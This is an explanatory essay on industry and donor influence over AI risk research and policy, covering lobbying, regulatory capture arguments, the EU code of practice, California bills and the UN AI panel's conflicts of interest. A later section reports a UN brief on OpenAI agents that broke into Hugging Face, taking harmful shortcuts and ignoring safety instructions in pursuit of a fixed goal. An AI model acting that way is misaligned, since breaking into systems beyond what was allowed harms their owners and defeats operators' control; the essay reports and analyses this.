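Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable new AI models in 2024, while universities still produced more of the highly cited research than companies did.

Companies also pay for research at universities. For a 2021 paper comparing large technology companies with tobacco companies, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Even if professors who take this money don't promote the companies' views, it may affect which subjects they study, since topics without funding tend to attract few doctoral students.

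Where researchers work seems to affect the priority they give to extinction less than one might expect. The UCL survey found little difference between companies and universities, but most of its respondents thought the industry had too much say over what the field studies.

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, whereas in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Any account of industry influence has to explain why AI executives would warn about their own technology.

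### What companies spend on politics

The United States requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, Anthropic about $3.1 million and OpenAI about $3.0 million. Only part of Meta's total concerned AI, because the company also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and competition.

Election spending is larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It reported raising $125 million that year. The group wants one light national framework instead of separate state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's AI safety law. By February 2026 Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

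That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. These sums date from early in the election year, and campaigns usually raise much of their money later. Most of the industry's early money opposed strict state rules, and a good part of the early money on the other side came from an AI company.

### Playing danger down, or playing it up

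Critics accuse AI companies of playing down the risks to avoid rules, and also of stressing distant risks for their own benefit. Talk of superintelligence makes a product sound powerful, may draw attention away from present harms, and could lead to **regulatory capture**, in which firms shape the rules meant to govern them to their own advantage.

Rules can help large firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a licence costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $5 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. The larger company might therefore welcome the licence.

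Andrew Ng made the second accusation in 2023, arguing that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said something similar. Meta gave its models away and would have suffered from strict rules on releasing them. LeCun therefore had as much reason to dismiss the fear as his rivals had to promote it, though that doesn't make him wrong.

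OpenAI's record offers some support for both accusations. In May 2023, Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable systems. The following month, *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. A company might well have done both because it wanted to look responsible with little sacrifice, or because it sincerely feared future systems and thought the European draft was badly designed.

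The capture argument, that large AI companies want rules in order to keep out small rivals, is weaker when a rule exempts small firms. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with large revenues, so its compliance costs can't keep out start-ups. SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, and OpenAI and Meta opposed it, which would be odd if the largest companies wanted rules for that purpose.

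#### The European code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, set out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

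Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation. This fits the second accusation well, since xAI accepted duties about catastrophic risks and rejected those about training data and copyright. But we can infer little about the industry from one company's choice, and most of the large developers accepted all three chapters.

Signing is also weak evidence of good intentions, because the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and the European Commission offered signatories a simpler way to show that they comply.

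The changes made to the code during drafting are more informative. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers would have to assess. By the third draft, assessing it had become optional. The final code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that the drafters had given AI companies privileged access through separate workshops.

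This is what critics fear when they say talk of catastrophe pushes present harms aside. But the drafters also had a legal reason for the change, because the AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the abilities of the most advanced models and covers discrimination in hiring or lending in other provisions. The group drafting the safety provisions also included researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, who had put catastrophic risks first long before the companies had any reason to lobby about the code. The change might have happened without industry pressure, and readers cannot tell from the final text how much difference the workshops made.

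#### Three bills in California

Competing AI companies don't always want the same rules. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU code or made agreements with the federal government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

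In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with the outside checks that SB 53 left out. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would require people who audit AI systems to register with the state and follow standards of conduct.

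Under the original SB 813, a developer could have paid for certification and then been harder to sue. The certifying bodies could have competed for customers by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when the sellers of mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The main protection against this was the state's power to withdraw its approval of a certifying body.

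AB 1405 offers companies much less, because registration gives them no defence in court and the standards for auditors make it harder to hire a friendly one. Support for the original SB 813 therefore fits the accusation of capture better than support for AB 1405 does. Legislators amend bills, so anyone citing the companies' support as evidence should check which version they backed.

None of these cases shows the whole industry acting together. As is ordinary in lobbying, each company's position mostly depends on what a rule would cost it, and companies become more willing to accept a rule as it requires less of them. Either accusation can be true without a conspiracy, and both can be true of the same company on different subjects.

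### Philanthropic money and safety research

The concern that company money shapes the research agenda also applies to donors' money. Much of the research on catastrophic AI risk depends on a few donors who were already worried about it. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

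Some of these donors have also financed AI companies. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and received a seat on its board. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy had also funded, through another organisation, fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers. Companies support friendly experts in a similar way, but these donors usually act out of conviction. A donor who only wanted to make money from AI could have done so without paying people to warn about it.

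A funder's convictions can bias research as easily as profit can. Open Philanthropy paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, but the results didn't favour its view, since the sceptics hardly moved and the worried group ended slightly less worried. The funder mainly influenced the choice of subject, since nobody paid the same people to debate discrimination or surveillance for eight weeks. Critics of AI Impacts raised a similar concern about which questions its funders thought worth asking.

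### The conflict report on the UN panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI was meant to be independent of these interests. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published on 25 September 2026, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. Four days earlier, the panel had released its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

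A conflict of interest is a situation in which someone's other interests could influence their judgement, so acknowledging one does not mean admitting that anybody changed a finding. Having a conflict may not be a lapse either, because officials expect to find some and have procedures for handling them. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, describes the panel's safeguards as a good example for others. He says officials assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nomination and agreed on steps such as recusal where necessary.

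When the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's AI panel, António Guterres stressed their independence. He said in the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that they would serve in a personal capacity, and that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Members serving in a personal capacity don't represent their employers, but their employers still pay their salaries. The UN's 40 nominees included Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, according to the Slovak news agency SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*.

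The public can't check how well the safeguards worked. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in July that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. It had also not published any member's declaration of interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. Other bodies handle declarations in various ways:

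- The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

On this scale, a private review of declarations would put the UN panel closest to the IPCC. But the IPCC's member governments decide its conflict-of-interest policy together, while the resolution that created the UN panel included no process for setting the panel's rules, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

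#### One member's overlapping roles

Published declarations could clarify cases such as Bengio's. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists him as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. The *Financial Times* reported when LawZero started in June 2025 that its donors included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. The panel's co-chair therefore leads an organisation supported by donors who had also financed Anthropic and OpenAI. Whether this is a concern depends on how much they gave, any conditions they attached, and whether he stepped back from particular decisions.

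British public money raises similar questions. Kahl describes a non-competitive £720,000 contract that the UK government announced in 2025 for Mila, the institute Bengio founded. The contract was to support the International AI Safety Report while Bengio chaired it. LawZero later received a grant of up to £697,756 from the Alignment Project, a research programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Bengio sits on the programme's advisory board.

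The government explained in a House of Lords answer that the board has no role in choosing who receives grants, which is an important protection. The answer did not cover which interests the board's members had declared. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. He is concerned that each institution may check its own decision properly while none checks how the roles affect one another.

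It is also unclear which way LawZero's donors would want a UN brief to lean. An investor in Anthropic might like a text that embarrassed OpenAI, or fear one that led governments to slow every developer. Bengio's views on AI risk were public before LawZero existed, so donors may have chosen him because of those views rather than influenced them.

#### Did the brief let companies off?

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a subtler form of the second accusation against the panel's brief. They argue that it treats a failure of corporate oversight as an unexplained problem inside the model. In their account, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and weak limits, and the agents took harmful shortcuts as a result. They object to wording such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which makes the software sound responsible.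 They also think companies present such failures as startling machine behaviour because it makes the models seem powerful.

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the definition of AI in the panel's July report leaves out the people who develop and train the models. He says it goes further in this direction than earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU.

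The criticism is partly fair. The brief gives legal liability much less attention than alignment and technical controls, and a court can hold a company responsible for a break-in without an estimate of extinction risk. Still, the panel blamed the company's conduct. The press release, the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The brief also includes a note that words like "goal" and "cheat" describe behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices".

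Liability has limits too. The panel mentions that causation is hard to prove and that losses may be too large for one firm to pay. If common training methods produce agents that ignore safety instructions, as the panel believes, other companies will not learn how to train their agents differently from a lawsuit against one firm, though they would have a strong reason to find out how.

Tucker and colleagues had already complained in July that the panel gave catastrophic risk more space than the harms of existing systems. That emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Those interests could shape the agenda without anyone being paid, just as a committee of labour economists would probably have started with jobs.

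The critics also have ties, which they disclose. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published all three critical articles, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Almost everyone who knows enough to assess the panel has some connection to it, to its funders or to the field it covers.

Governments are interested parties too. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest at the General Assembly involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. The panel is easy to confuse with the AI for Good Global Commission, a separate body convened by the UN and its telecommunications agency. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reports that the head of Salesforce co-chairs the commission and that its members include Amazon's chief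 executive and a co-founder of Anthropic.

#### Should experts with industry ties be excluded?

The EU set stricter rules for the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, and they must keep their declarations of interests up to date. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, had pressed for strict independence and warned that AI providers could challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial.

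The EU's rule makes sense for a body whose advice can lead to a penalty. For a panel that only summarises research, it would exclude people who have seen how companies test their systems. There is a reasonable case for including a few of them, provided they declare their interests and don't write the passages about their employers. The rule also covers only ties to AI providers, so a member could get most of their funding from a donor with firm views about AI and still qualify.

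### Checks a reader can apply

Readers can first check who funded a report and what else the funder owns. In the passive smoking reviews, an author's ties to the tobacco industry predicted the conclusion far better than anything in the article did. The funder of a report on AI may be a company, a foundation whose donors hold shares in one, or a government that wants its own AI industry to grow. If the funder gains from the conclusion, readers have reason to find a second source before relying on the report.

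A funder can also shape the debate by choosing which questions get asked, without touching the answers. Little's committee produced real findings about heredity, which were useful to the tobacco companies mainly because they weren't about smoking. Similarly, a survey that asks only about extinction, or only about bias, will produce figures only on that risk. UCL's open question let researchers name their own worries.

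Data that only one party holds deserve more caution than data anyone can examine. Exxon's projections were sound, but the public couldn't compare them with the company's advertising until journalists and researchers found the documents decades later. An AI company's claim that its model is safe, or alarmingly capable, is much stronger if outsiders with full access ran the tests and were free to publish the results. The UN panel warns about tests that developers run on their own systems, but as Tucker and colleagues point out, it relies on evidence from developers for many of its own claims about what AI can do.

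The last check is whether people without a stake in AI reach the same view as those with one. They do on fraud and cyberattacks, and the companies whose systems the criminals use agree. Superforecasters, who have no career in AI to protect, put the risk of extinction far lower than AI specialists did, but they also know less about the technology and have underestimated its progress before. Since so few experts have neither money nor a reputation at stake, it also helps to look for people whose conclusions went against their own interests, such as an employee who resigned over safety or a safety researcher who lowered an earlier estimate.
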